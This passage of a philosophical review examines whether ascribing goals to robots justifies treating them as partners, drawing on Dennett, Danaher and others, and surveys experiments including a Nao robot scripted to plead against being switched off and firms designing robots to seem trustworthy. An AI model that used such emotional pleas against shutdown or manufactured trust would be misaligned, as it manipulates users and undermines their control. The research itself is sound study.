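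In their 2023 reply, Clark and Fischer accept that both stances have merit but object that a stance is one-sided. Anyone can take the intentional stance towards anything, but someone who interprets a depiction has to work out what its makers meant it to depict. A visitor to Florence, for example, can't decide for herself that Michelangelo's David depicts an apple picker.

They are right about the toast, because nothing about Smooth's beliefs or goals explains why Beth should raise a glass to it, whereas the character it depicts plainly expected her to. But their account fits less well when an owner has to predict where her robot will go, because she needs to know what its cameras can see rather than where the character seems to be looking. A robot with a planner also differs from a puppet, because a stored goal steers the robot's wheels, while the puppeteer, and never the puppet's wishes,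 moves the puppet. An owner who relies on that stored goal is not pretending, although she may be when she thanks the robot afterwards.

Several critics replied that people treat robots as real social agents, not as depictions of them. Clark and Fischer answer that the emotions and achievements in these encounters are real but do not make the robot a real agent, just as real tears at a film do not make the heroine real. Another commentary, *Who's there?*, argues that people have limited social abilities too, and that all social interaction involves depicting roles. This is partly right, since a shop assistant who says "Have a nice day" is also playing a part, but she can stop playing it. Clark and Fischer describe a human employee who broke off from her official duties to chat and then went back to them, which few of the robots they knew could do. They also note that employees and robots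 both act on someone else's authority. If a bakery server cheats a customer, he blames her and holds the bakery legally responsible, but if Asimo dents his car, he goes straight to whoever is responsible for the robot.

### A stance for machines

In *The AI-Stance*, the philosophers Anna Strasser and Michael Wilby argue that some dealings with robots are neither pretence nor mere tool use. They reject the view, which they attribute to Donald Davidson, that only a creature with a large and coherent system of beliefs can act intentionally, because infants do things jointly with adults long before they have such a system. They also reject Searle's view that only living things can have minds, because there may be more than one way to be an agent. They therefore propose a stance between the design stance and the intentional stance.

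Someone who takes the AI-stance towards a machine treats it as fully rational about means and as having no view about ends. An owner who wants the table cleared can leave the method entirely to her robot, which may be better at it than she is, but she should not expect it to ask whether clearing the table is worth doing. She should also expect it to act rationally only within the range of tasks its makers designed it for. Strasser and Wilby quote Dennett's remark that Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, would stop being a tool and "become a colleague" if it could fully join in giving and evaluating reasons.

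This is a sensible description of many robots, but it may not require a new stance. In Dennett's example, a person playing chess against a computer already takes its goals as given and expects it to be rational only about chess. Strasser and Wilby worry that the intentional stance suggests full moral agency, though they grant that Dennett did not think so. A robot's owner who understands the stance as Dennett did can follow all their recommendations.

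Their proposal differs more from his on responsibility. They think the AI-stance lets people assign a machine a limited share of moral responsibility for what it does with them, for instance when it acts too fast for anyone to intervene. But they also say it seems senseless to blame or forgive a machine and that nobody knows how to punish one. If the robot drops a tray of glasses, it is hard to see what its share would consist of. They mention liability insurance for machines as a subject for future research, but insurance would pay for the glasses whether or not the robot was to blame.

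## Whether having goals is enough to be treated as a partner

The owner of the tea-fetching robot thanks it, plans her evenings around it and feels slightly mean when she switches it off. If a friend teased her about this, she might say that the robot is plainly trying to help her. Spelled out, her defence is an argument with four premises:

1. She reliably predicts what the robot will do by ascribing goals to it.
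2. Anything people can reliably predict in this way is an intentional system, so the robot is one.
3. An intentional system has goals in the sense that matters.
4. People may treat anything that has goals in that sense as a partner.

If all four premises are true, she may treat the robot as a partner. But the argument works only if "the sense that matters" means the same thing in premises 3 and 4. What she is entitled to do also depends on whether "may" expresses a predictive, cooperative or moral licence.

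### Whether the predictions are reliable

In a 1973 paper on mechanism and moral responsibility, Dennett borrowed an example from Dean Wooldridge's book *The Machinery of the Brain*. A *Sphex* wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to the edge of her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If somebody moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the edge and checks the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times. Someone who had watched only undisturbed wasps could have predicted their behaviour well by supposing that a wasp wants to be sure her burrow is safe.

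The robot may be like the wasp, as were the simulated robots that kept reaching for an object after researchers had replaced it. But Dennett's discussion also helps the owner. He imagined a designer giving the wasp a routine for coping with a moved cricket, then another for the next trick, and so on, until nobody would call its behaviour rigid. Some further situation would always expose its rigidity, but Dennett thought this was true of any finite mechanism, including a human being. So the owner only has to show that her predictions hold in the situations where she relies on them.

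Another of Dennett's examples shows when a guest can no longer rely on the robot's goals. A man asks whether a desk calculator will give 108 as the product of 18 and 6. Dennett works it out on paper and says yes. The man replies that he knows it should, but his wife designed it and she is no mathematician. Dennett can't answer him by assuming that the calculator is well designed, because that is what the man is asking about. Similarly, a guest who asks whether the robot can be trusted near her toddler wants to know whether it does what it is supposed to do, and "It wants to be careful" doesn't tell her that.

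### Whether the robot is an intentional system

Premise 2 is true by definition, but Wilson (1984), in *Functionalism and Moral Personhood*, found a problem with how Dennett applied the definition. Dennett sometimes wrote as if a computer were an intentional system because somebody takes the intentional stance toward it. If so, the robot would stop being an intentional system whenever a technician treated it only as a mechanism, and become one again when its owner treated it as having beliefs and goals.

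Dennett's later view avoids this problem. If it is a matter of fact whether the stance would work, the owner and the technician can agree that the robot is an intentional system at all hours. This agreement is limited, because the definition leaves open whether the robot really has beliefs or goals.

### Goals in the sense that matters

On Dennett's bolder 1981 view, the robot has goals, at least to some degree. Premise 3 is then true if the relevant sense of "having goals" is the one that matters for prediction. But a partner may need goals in a stronger sense.

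In *Dennett's Compatibilism Considered*, Puttergill (1997) argues that Dennett's kind of intentional explanation is not enough for agency or moral responsibility. He imagines a woman who smashes a Ming vase. We don't blame her if she had an epileptic seizure, because she did not really do anything. We do blame her if she broke the vase because she could not own it and didn't want anyone else to. A robot might drop a cup because its gripper jammed, or throw the cup away because it had classified it as rubbish. A goal explains what happened only in the second case, but the cup's owner will not blame the robot in either. Explaining behaviour by goals separates actions from accidents, but it is not enough to justify blame.

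According to Puttergill, we blame people from a different stance, which he calls the folk stance. From this stance, we take a person to be the real source of what she does, so that "the buck must stop" with her. He thinks rationality in Dennett's sense is only a matter of good design. Requiring someone to be the real source of her actions excludes the robot, but it may also exclude people if everything they do has causes in their brains.

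Dennett's 1973 paper answers this worry. The calculator's circuits make it show 108, but 108 is still the right answer. An argument can change what a person does, though not the course of a cannonball, because it reaches her ears and then affects her brain. According to Dennett, responsibility depends on whether an input works as information or bypasses the person's reasoning. A man who flinches when someone creeps up behind him and yells "flinch, please!" in his ear is not granting a request. "It's only a machine" is therefore a poor objection to the owner's argument. The owner should ask instead whether the robot's goals respond to information.

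Dennett imagines a surgeon who plants in a man called Tom the belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. When Tom mentions this brother, somebody asks for his name. If Tom is otherwise rational, he will notice that he has no name, face or memory to go with the belief, and will give it up. If he insists that he is an only child *and* has an older brother, the surgeon has damaged his rationality so badly that he is not responsible for acting on the belief. If the surgeon also planted a whole childhood of false memories, Dennett would excuse Tom as long as a reasonable person taking normal care could not have uncovered the fraud. Dennett concluded that nobody can simply insert a belief, because it has to survive conflicts with whatever else the person believes. He thought the same was true of desires and intentions. A person is not responsible for where a fixed, obsessive implanted desire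 leads him, but if relevant considerations could change the desire, he is responsible for keeping it.

An engineer gave the robot the goal of bringing tea, much as the surgeon gave Tom the belief that he has a brother. If the robot keeps bringing tea after its owner says she has given up caffeine, the goal is as fixed as an obsession, but if it offers her water instead, it is responding to her reason, as in the test with the stair gate. The difference between robots and people is again one of degree, since people did not choose all their goals themselves either.

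Her argument therefore uses "goals" in two senses. Premises 1 and 2 show at most that the robot has goals in the sense that attributing them to it helps us predict its behaviour. Premise 4 is far more plausible if "goals" means goals that a thing can reconsider when somebody gives it a reason to.

### The three kinds of licence

Premise 4 also has to say what treating something as a partner involves. The three licences permit different things and require different support.

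| Licence | What the owner may do | What gives her good reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Expect the robot to do what would serve the goals she ascribes to it | Such predictions come true in the situations where she uses them |
| Cooperative | Leave part of a common task to the robot and plan her own part around it | The robot's goals fit hers, it adjusts to what she does, and it fails rarely enough for the task |
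| Moral | Regard the robot as having claims on her, or regard it as answerable to her | Something about the robot makes it capable of having claims or of answering for what it does |

If the licence is predictive, premise 4 is true but pointless, because she had that licence at premise 1.

If it is cooperative, premise 4 is false as it stands. A chess opponent has goals, and so does a burglar, and one predicts both of them by ascribing goals without leaving any part of a common task to either. The owner needs further evidence, and how much she needs depends on the task. Suppose that leaving the cups to the robot saves her two minutes when all goes well and costs her ten minutes of sweeping when it drops one. If p is the probability that all goes well, relying on it is worthwhile when

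2p > 10(1 − p), that is, when p > 10/12, or about 0.83.

In general, if success brings a benefit b and failure does harm c, she needs the probability of success p to be greater than c / (b + c). Suppose she is thinking of letting the robot close the stair gate behind a toddler. This saves her a few seconds, and she might regard a failure as a hundred thousand times as bad as losing them, so p would have to be above 0.99999. The robot may "want" the gate closed as much as it "wants" the cups in the dishwasher, but she has a cooperative licence only for the cups.

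Whether she is justified in relying on the robot to handle the cups depends on what it does when she is in its way, when her plans change and when it can't manage its share. This is true however philosophers settle whether the robot really has goals. People rely on guide dogs on the same basis, usually without any theory of what dogs believe.

### Dennett's two choices

Dennett's 1973 paper addresses the moral reading of premise 4 because he thought MacKay and Strawson had accepted something like it. In MacKay's view, once we deal with a body at the personal level and call him Joe, he and we have claims on each other, and we may not rightly tamper with his brain or feel free to take his body apart. Strawson wrote that someone whose attitude toward a person is wholly objective can at most pretend to quarrel or reason with him. Dennett read both as holding that adopting the personal or participant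 attitude toward something means admitting it to the moral community.

Dennett objected that this merges two choices. The first is to take the intentional stance toward something, such as a chess program, and he saw no moral dimension in it. He held that nobody is guilty of a monstrosity for dismantling the computer they play chess with, "or even the robot with whom one has long conversations". The second is to take a moral stance toward the thing, and so to view it as a person, which Dennett called the personal stance. He granted that people might often find the second choice psychologically irresistible once they had made the first, but he insisted that the two were logically distinct.

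Dennett gives the example of a hunter who stalks a tiger by asking himself what he would do if someone were hunting him. The hunter has taken the intentional stance toward the tiger, perhaps very effectively. We may be somewhat inclined to disapprove of hunting such a wily animal, but Dennett thought it would be hard to show that the hunter was acting immorally or contradicting himself.

A chess player can take the intentional stance toward an opponent without feeling any warmth, and many people are sentimental about their cars without taking it. Dennett thought that a gardener's care for his flowers, or a miser's for his coins, could not amount to moral commitment because neither man ascribes beliefs and desires to what he cares for. The intentional stance is therefore necessary for any moral stance, but it is not itself a moral stance. If the robot's owner polishes its casing and frets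 about scratches, she may be caring for it as the gardener cares for his flowers, even though she ascribes goals to it at other times.

Dennett did not think that talking to something made a moral difference either. Communication in Grice's sense is common only where there is some trust, and this may be why people suppose that everyone they can talk to belongs to their moral community. Dennett drew only the practical conclusion that seeming trustworthy, "by hook or by crook", helps you influence something that can communicate. A firm that sells talking robots could likewise conclude that seeming trustworthy would help it influence its customers.

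The tiger example shows that a person can consistently ascribe goals to something and deny that she owes it anything. It does not show when she *should* go further and take the personal stance, and Dennett says little about that in the 1973 paper. He described moral commitment as also just a choice, one that is relative to a person's ends and cannot be proved right or wrong. If that were all, we could criticise neither a woman who took the personal stance toward her robot nor a neighbour who refused to take it toward the woman. His 1976 conditions of personhood give more detail about what a being must be like to deserve the personal stance, though they too begin with ascribing beliefs and desires.

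Wilson objected that these conditions admit both too few beings and too many. A robber tying up his victim needs to think only about ropes and weight, so he never takes the stance that moral commitment presupposes and would seem to have no obligation to the victim. Nor would anyone have an obligation to a starving stranger on another continent, since nobody is trying to predict her behavior. Wilson also imagined a computer so sophisticated that its designer could deal with it only as a fellow communicator, while the computer could explain everything the designer did from his own design. The designer would have to treat the computer as a moral agent and accept that the computer would be mistaken to treat him as one.

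Dennett's later view answers these cases as it answered the technician with the screwdriver. The intentional stance would work toward the victim, the stranger and the designer, whether or not anybody is taking it. But this does not answer Wilson's other examples. A newborn baby is hard to predict by ascribing goals to her, yet few people doubt that she has strong claims on us. We also feel bound to keep our promises to a comatose man and to let him die with dignity. It is hard to see how goals could be what matters if a being can apparently have moral claims without many goals that anyone could use to predict it, while the chess computer seems to have goals but no claims.

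### The essay on counterfeit people

Fifty years later, in an essay in *The Atlantic* called "The Problem With Counterfeit People", Dennett proposed making it a crime to create or distribute AI systems that pass for human beings, just as it is a crime to forge banknotes. He feared that whoever controlled such systems could exploit people's fears and control their attention, and that this would destroy trust and with it democracy. He wanted manufacturers to build in something like the hidden pattern that lets machines recognize banknotes, with severe penalties for removing it.

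The essay also explains why such systems are dangerous. Dennett writes that we are inclined to treat anything that talks sensibly "as a person", and he describes this as "adopting what I have called the 'intentional stance'" (quoted in Schliesser, 2023, *Counterfeit digital persons*). He adds that the inclination is almost impossible to resist, even for experts. Taken literally, the quoted sentence merges the two choices that he had criticized MacKay and Strawson for merging.

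Some readers saw a deeper inconsistency. In the comments on *Dennett on AI*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, one reader doubted that Dennett would have much ground to object if someone told him it was *useful* to treat these counterfeit people as if they were real. Another complained that for forty years Dennett had counted a system as intentional to the extent that one could predict its behavior by taking the intentional stance, and that he now had to explain how to tell real intentional systems from counterfeit ones.

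*The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people*, an essay from the same year, bases the charge on Dennett's view of philosophical zombies, imagined beings that behave exactly like conscious people but have no experiences. Dennett thought the idea made no sense, because anything that matched a conscious person in every observable way would also be conscious. The author gave both of Dennett's arguments to the language model Claude 2, which replied that Dennett should say the same of an AI system that behaved just like a human being. That follows only if the system matches us in every observable way, and the author doubted that the models of 2023 did. After exchanging emails with Dennett, the author also came to think that Dennett's position allowed for something to be conscious without being a person.

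Another commenter at Daily Nous gave the best answer to the critics. Dennett was worried about counterfeit *people*, said nothing about counterfeit intentional systems, and had never held that being a person was the same as being an intentional system. Schliesser agrees that the inference runs only from intentional systems to persons. Persons are intentional systems, so whatever is true of every intentional system is true of them, but much that is true of persons need not be true of an intentional system. A robot that passes for a person may therefore be a counterfeit person and still really have the goal of fetching tea.

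The argument from usefulness fails for a different reason. Dennett's theory appeals only to usefulness for prediction. Ascribing goals to a chatbot may help predict its next answer, but treating it as a person may be useful mainly to the company that wants its customers to stay in the conversation. Even if some AI systems deserved to be called persons, Dennett would still have reason to fear a company that could produce a million of them and tell them all what to say.

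The sentence about the intentional stance is still careless. Schliesser reads it charitably as the psychological claim that people tend to confer personhood on whatever they take the stance toward. This fits Dennett's 1973 remark about a choice that people may find irresistible. This reading also makes the sentence an argument against the owner's premise 4, since a tendency that a manufacturer can trigger at will is not a good reason to confer personhood.

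Schliesser mentions the opposite policy of treating every intentional system as a person and reorganizing political and social life accordingly. Few philosophers would go that far, but several would give robots more than Dennett did.

### Judging robots by how they behave

In October 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it was granting citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a human-like face. Sarah Porter, who founded a conference on AI, responded that she was putting her smartphone in a dress, calling it Isobel and teaching it to walk. Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, treats her joke as a challenge to his view that a good enough performance can be sufficient for moral status.

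Danaher calls his theory ethical behaviourism. It holds that if a robot consistently behaves roughly like another being, and we base our duties to that being on its behaviour, we must either accept the same duties to the robot or reconsider that basis. A robot that behaved like a dog in pain would have the same claim as a dog not to be hurt. We might also have duties not to damage a robot, erase its memories or switch it off without a strong moral reason. Danaher thinks the required behaviour may not be very demanding, so robots could soon qualify if they do not already.

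An ethical behaviourist such as Danaher can agree that animals have moral status because they feel. He does not equate pain with pain behaviour, but he holds that we can only infer other creatures' feelings from what we observe. Danaher therefore thinks we should treat a philosophical zombie exactly as we treat anybody else, since nothing could ever show us that it was one.

Danaher defends this against several objections. He answers those who think only living things can have moral status by imagining that a loving spouse of twenty years turns out to be a silicon-based alien from the Andromeda galaxy. It would be cruel, he argues, to stop caring about them because of a laboratory report. The philosopher Michael Hauskeller argues that a robot's behaviour expresses nothing because its programming already explains it. Danaher replies that evolution and upbringing also shape human behaviour.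 He gives little weight to people's ownership of robots, because people once owned other people. He also rejects the claim that a robot's displays of pain must be a deception. If a friend limps into your office complaining about his leg and you see him jumping up and down the next day, you infer from his later behaviour that he was pretending, without any access to his inner life.

*Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020) argues that the theory is strongest if it relies on inference to the best explanation. We should then believe that a robot is in pain if pain best explains its behaviour. But then it matters how the robot was built. Suppose a dog whimpers nine times in ten when it is in pain and one time in twenty when it isn't. A whimper is then eighteen times as probable if the dog is in pain, so it is strong evidence of pain. If a manufacturer has programmed a robot to whimper whenever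 something hits it, a whimper is equally probable whether or not the robot can feel pain, so even a thousand whimpers shouldn't make its owner any surer that it can.

Danaher could answer that we know dogs whimper when in pain only from their other behaviour. But each of us also knows from experience that pain makes us cry out, and dogs share our ancestry and have similar nerves. The alien story is convincing partly because nobody built the alien to seem loving. If the doctors had instead found a manual listing every affectionate remark of the past twenty years, with notes on which ones would best persuade the customer to renew the contract, most husbands and wives would at least begin to wonder whether the affection was real.

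Danaher defines behaviour broadly enough to include observable activity in the brain, so he could count the manual and the robot's program as evidence too. Under his theory, we should then judge robots by everything we can observe about them, which is sensible. But the theory would no longer support his claim that what goes on inside a robot does not matter ethically, since engineers can observe much of it.

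Someone might still prefer to treat robots well in case they can feel. This takes little effort if it only means not kicking them. But if robots can't feel, treating them well can do harm when people give them time and money they would otherwise have given each other, or take risks to rescue a robot from a fire.

Even if ethical behaviourism is right, it does not establish the robot owner's premise 4. Danaher compares robots with beings that already have moral status, and the comparison has to involve the behaviour that supports that status. The tea-fetching robot behaves like something with a goal, but it doesn't flinch, nurse an injury or avoid the place where something hurt it. And because Danaher's argument is about what people owe robots, it gives the owner no reason to think that the robot owes *her* anything.

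### Letting the relationship decide

The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel take a relational approach to robots. On their view, a thing's moral standing depends on how we encounter it and what place it has among us. We do not first establish its properties and then work out how to treat it. *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* calls this approach ethical relationism and considers it, along with ethical behaviourism, among the most promising ways of granting robots moral status on minimal grounds.

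This approach describes some of our moral life well. People who keep both pigs and dogs seldom compare the animals' nervous systems before deciding how to treat them. Similarly, someone who has owned a robot for ten years, and whose children learned to walk holding on to it, may think it would be wrong to throw it away. She may well be right, and she can think so without believing that the robot can feel.

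Relationships can be unjust or artificial, which is a problem for the relational approach. For centuries slave owners treated other people as property, yet those people had full moral status. Conversely, a company could design a robot to become part of a family within a week. A relationist can fairly answer that the approach does not endorse every attitude people have, and that we can criticize a relationship for being closed or exploitative. But it is hard to say what was wrong with slavery without mentioning what slaves suffered and what they wanted for themselves, and those are facts about the slaves regardless of how anyone related to them.

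The relational approach supports the owner's attachment but not her argument. If ten years of family life give the robot some standing, they do so whether or not it has goals. On a relational view, the teddy bear that Wilson says was once his closest confidant may have a better claim on him than a new robot with excellent planning software.

### A practical defence

One can also defend treating robots as if they had intentions without deciding whether they have minds, since the intentions are part of how users make sense of the robot. Most people who deal with a complicated robot cannot read its code, and ascribing intentions to it may be the only workable way for them to understand it. Designers should therefore make robots whose behaviour people can understand in this way. Such a design is honest as long as people know beforehand that the robot is a machine and roughly how it works.

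This defence justifies ascribing intentions to robots to predict what they will do. It also helps justify doing so to cooperate with them, since it is easier to share a task with a robot whose next move one can predict. But calling this the only workable way is an overstatement, since owners also predict their robots' behaviour from habits and regular mistakes.

A more serious problem is that the defence relies on people limiting the practice. If Dennett was right that the personal stance can be psychologically irresistible, telling people that a robot is a machine may not stop them from taking it. Experiments are needed to find out how strong the pull is and whether disclosure weakens it. A defender can reply that designers should then do more than disclose. On this view, they may make a robot's goals readable but should not have it simulate grievances. They could, for instance, have the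 robot indicate what it cannot perceive, and leave out sighs and whimpers that don't help anyone predict what it will do.

### Feelings and the phenomenal stance

Danaher's examples mostly concern pain, and Dennett's conditions left out newborn babies, among other beings. This suggests that moral concern depends on whether something can feel, not on whether it has goals. Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack developed the idea in 2006. They used the term "phenomenal stance" for regarding something as a subject of experience, which can suffer or enjoy itself. They held that this stance differs from the intentional stance, and that moral concern comes from the phenomenal stance.

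A commenter at Daily Nous pointed out that Dennett never tried to explain pain or consciousness just by showing that the intentional stance predicts a whole person. His account of them depends on what goes on in particular systems within the brain. So on his theory, two things could be about equally predictable from the intentional stance even if only one of them was conscious. Their behavior would differ in some details, but an owner who only wants to know which way her robot will turn does not look at every detail.

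The phenomenal stance also explains why we are inclined to disapprove of the hunter better than Dennett's view that the tiger is wily enough to deserve the intentional stance. A good chess program is at least as wily, and nobody feels bad about beating one. If the hunter were stalking a mechanical tiger that was just as cunning but could not feel, most of the disapproval would disappear. If he had trapped a slow, stupid animal that lay whimpering, we would disapprove more, even though it takes very little ingenuity to predict an animal that cannot move.

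The view has limits. Wilson's comatose man may feel nothing, and we still think we should keep our promises to him. Some philosophers also think frustrated desires can be bad for someone who never finds out, as when a friend secretly breaks a promise to look after her garden. If so, goals might matter morally without any feeling about how they turn out. But these examples involve people who have, or once had, a life they cared about. Extending the point to something that has never cared about anything requires a further argument, beyond the fact that it stores a record such as "cup, table, deliver".

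A user can be mistaken in ascribing feelings to a robot, just as she can in ascribing goals to it. The phenomenal stance may explain why she feels concern for the robot, but she has good reason for that concern only if there is some real chance that the robot feels. Danaher would say that she can judge this only from what she can observe, and he would be right. But she can observe what the manual says and whether the robot ever does anything about a supposed pain other than report it.

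The ability to suffer would not be enough to make a robot a partner in every sense. Its owner would have duties to it, as she would to a cat, but a cat does not owe anyone an apology for knocking over the milk. To be answerable to her, the robot would have to be able to understand a complaint and change its goals for a reason, as Tom can about his brother in Cleveland but the wasp cannot about her cricket. If the robot can neither suffer nor answer for what it does, its owner does not wrong it by switching it off halfway to the table. She frustrates its goal only in the sense of "goal" that helped her predict where it was going.

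## What happens when people treat robots as partners

Dennett suspected that people who predict something by ascribing beliefs and goals to it may be unable to resist treating it as a person. He offered no experiments to support this psychological claim. Researchers have since tested parts of it by having children watch a robot go into a closet despite its objections, inviting students to switch a robot off, and filling a hallway with artificial smoke.

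To show that attribution *causes* social treatment, researchers have to change what people ascribe to a robot while keeping its behaviour the same, and see whether people treat it differently. If they only measure attribution and treatment in the same people, both may depend on something else, such as a fondness for gadgets. If they change the robot's behaviour, they can learn whether that affects how people treat it, but not whether it does so by changing what people ascribe to the robot.

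### Robovie in the closet

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, introduced 90 children, thirty each aged 9, 12 and 15, to a humanoid robot. Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, which talked about an aquarium, asked for help moving a ball out of its way, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. During the next round of the game, an experimenter came in and told Robovie to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie said that this was unfair, that she had hurt its feelings and that it was scared of being alone in the dark, but she led it in by the arm anyway.

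Afterwards, 54 per cent of the children said it was not all right to put Robovie in the closet, compared with 98 per cent for a person and none for a broom. The researchers also applied a stricter test of moral reasoning. To pass, a child had to say that the act was wrong, say that it would be wrong even in a country where everyone did it, and give fairness or harm as the reason. For Robovie, 31 per cent passed, compared with 74 per cent for a person.

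The stricter test matters because people can object to mistreating a robot without caring about the robot. Kahn and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 76 per cent of children appeared to grant moral standing to AIBO, a robot dog, compared with 86 per cent for a live dog. But two of the study's five questions asked whether it was all right to destroy AIBO or throw it in the rubbish, and a child might object to doing either to an expensive computer.

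The children's answers also depended on who was mistreating Robovie. Few objected to a person selling it, but 63 per cent said it would be wrong for aliens to sell it if they arrived on an Earth that had robots but no people. Most children disapproved of putting Robovie in the closet when asked, but hardly any said anything while it was happening. More than half looked at the first experimenter, perhaps to see what she would do.

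Attributing a mind to the robot and showing moral concern for it usually went together. When the researchers grouped the children by their answers, 29 scored high on ascribing a mind to Robovie, treating it as a social being and granting it moral standing. Another 25 had moderate to low scores on all three. But 28 scored high on the first two and only moderately on the third, and eight granted Robovie a good deal of moral standing but ascribed little mind to it.

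The Robovie study doesn't show that ascribing a mind to the robot caused the children's moral concern, because every child saw the same scene. No child met a Robovie that went without protesting, so the study also can't show how much the protest mattered. A hidden operator controlled the robot because it could not have held these conversations by itself. When an interviewer mentioned another child's suggestion that a person at a computer was controlling Robovie, 81 per cent of the children disagreed.

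### A robot that asks to stay on

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, varied whether the robot protested against being switched off. They analysed the behaviour of 85 people, nearly all students, who each spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with the small humanoid Nao. Nao joked and talked about itself with a randomly chosen half of them, and kept strictly to the task with the others. An experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that the computer needed time to save the data, and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot."

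Again at random, Nao either stayed silent or begged people not to switch it off, saying it was scared that it would not "brighten up again". Only 1 of the 42 people whose robot stayed silent left it on, compared with 13 of the 43 who heard it object. Because the objection was assigned at random, the difference is good evidence that it caused some people to leave the robot on, though most still switched it off. Whether Nao had been chatty or businesslike made no clear difference.

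On average, the people who switched Nao off waited 4.7 seconds before doing so when it was silent and 10 seconds when it objected. They hesitated longest, for about 14 seconds, when a businesslike Nao suddenly pleaded. Horstmann and colleagues had expected a friendly robot to have the stronger effect. They suggest that the plea was harder to make sense of when it contradicted the robot's earlier behavior.

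Of the 14 people who left Nao on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will. People also said they had been free to choose, were curious what it would do next, or feared doing something wrong. In giving some of these reasons, people ascribed a fear or a wish to the robot, which fits Dennett's suspicion. But people often give reasons after the fact, and the researchers did not measure separately whether the objection changed what people ascribed to Nao.

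A request can also change behaviour without changing anyone's view of a robot's mind. If a sticker on Nao had said "Please leave on", some people would probably have obeyed it. An experiment could compare the frightened plea with a plain request to stay on until the computer had saved the data. If both worked equally well, pity for the robot would explain little of the effect.

People who pity a robot may still mistreat it. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which Christoph Bartneck's team asked people to give a robot electric shocks for its mistakes. The participants showed compassion and discomfort, but all of them went up to the maximum of 450 volts when an experimenter urged them on.

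### Sharing control with iCub

Carrying plates with someone feels different from watching them carry plates, partly because each person feels some control over the result. Psychologists call this feeling of control over an action and its effects the sense of agency. They measure it indirectly through intentional binding, the tendency to judge a voluntary action and its result as closer together in time than they were.

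Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022), in *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency over humanoid robot actions*, looked for this effect with iCub. People watched a rotating clock hand and reported where it had been when a key was pressed. They pressed the key themselves in one part of the experiment, and iCub pressed it in the other. In some blocks of trials, a tone sounded a quarter of a second after each press. On average, people placed the press about 15 milliseconds later, closer to the tone, in those blocks. Roselli and colleagues found this shift for iCub's presses as well as people's own, and concluded that people can have a "vicarious" sense of agency over the robot's actions.

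Before the experiment, the participants filled in a questionnaire about how readily they ascribe intentionality to robots. Those who did so more readily showed a stronger shift for iCub's presses. The result comes from 30 people, and its 95 per cent confidence interval, 0.44 to 12.35, only just excluded zero. Because the questionnaire came first, the time with iCub cannot have produced the scores. But the researchers measured this readiness and did not change it, so the result shows only a correlation. People who readily ascribe intentions to robots may also pay closer attention to them, for example, and that could explain the stronger shift.

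Two experiments came closer to a causal test by changing what people believed about a robot. In *When performing actions with robots, attribution of intentionality affects the sense of joint agency*, Navare, Ciardo and colleagues (2024) had people perform a task with the robot iCub. The researchers presented it as an intentional agent in one condition and as a mechanical artefact in the other. Participants felt they shared control with iCub only when it was presented as an intentional agent.

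The other experiment, by Anna Stenzel and her colleagues, used a task in which two partners sit side by side and each responds to a different signal. People are usually slower when their own signal appears on their partner's side, apparently because they keep the partner's response in mind. Stenzel's participants showed this effect with a robot when they thought it decided for itself, using its cameras and a neural network in its body, but not when they thought an outside computer was triggering its movements in a fixed order. *The joint Simon effect depends on perceived agency, but not intentionality, of the alternative action* points out that the second description also made the action seem to come from outside the robot's body. Participants may therefore have stopped treating the robot as the one acting, regardless of what they thought about its intentions.

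*Investigating the role of sensorimotor versus contextual cues in the sense of joint agency* (2026), by Navare, Hobbelink and colleagues, limits what can be concluded from the 2024 result. A hidden person controlled the robot, so its timing was exactly human. The researchers told participants truthfully in one session that a person was controlling it, and falsely in another that it was following a program. Participants' estimates of time did not differ between their own actions and their partner's, whether the partner was a human or the robot. The researchers concluded that human timing may be enough to produce a sense of joint control, whatever intentions people ascribe. This evidence is weaker than a measured difference would be, and the researchers only expected people to ascribe less intention to the programmed robot. Even so, an owner might feel that she and her robot are acting together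 simply because it hands her the cup at the right moment.

The measure is also open to some doubt. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) found that binding tracked the sense of agency when two people worked together, but not when a person worked with a computer. If the same is true of robots, a shift of a few milliseconds may not indicate how it feels to share a task with one.

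Treating a robot as a partner can be a cause of adopting the intentional stance as well as a result of it, as Abubshait and colleagues argued. *Task sharing with the humanoid robot iCub increases the likelihood of adopting the intentional stance* (Navare, Kompatsiari and colleagues, 2022) measured people's views before and after a shared task with iCub, and found that they were more likely to see the robot as intentional afterwards.

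People can also come to like a robot without ascribing more mental states to it. Willemse and Wykowska (2019), in *In natural interaction with embodied robots, we prefer it when they follow our gaze*, had people look at objects beside an iCub robot introduced under two names. Between sessions, an experimenter pretended to change the robot's identity. "Jimmy" looked at the same object as the person in 80 per cent of trials, and "Dylan" in only 20 per cent. Of the 25 people with usable data, 19 preferred Jimmy. But the two robots' scores on the iCub questionnaire were 40.4 and 37.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

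These experiments give Dennett's suspicion limited support. Describing a robot as intentional can make people feel more in control of what they do with it, at least under some conditions. None of the experiments showed that changing what people ascribed to a robot made them think they owed it more.

### Better coordination and a weaker sense of control

A feeling of joint control is useful if it helps people anticipate what their partner will do. Navare and colleagues' 2024 experiment also recorded brain activity, and the results suggested that people who thought iCub was intentional could predict the effects of its actions about as accurately as the effects of their own. It also helps when a robot follows a person's gaze. Willemse and Wykowska's participants looked back at Jimmy's face about 76 milliseconds sooner when the robot had followed their gaze than when it had not. Dylan seldom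 followed their gaze, and when it did, they did not look back any sooner.

An owner may therefore find it easier to hand cups to a robot that looks where she looks. But people may glance faster and feel more in control without clearing the table any better. To show a practical benefit, researchers would need to compare the number of dropped cups and collisions between people who think of the robot as intentional and people who think of it as a machine.

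People can also feel less in control of their own actions when they act with a robot. In *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, Ciardo and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect with a robot and with another person, but not with a mechanical device. They were concerned about robot-assisted care in hospitals, where a nurse who feels less in control of an outcome may also feel less responsible for checking it.

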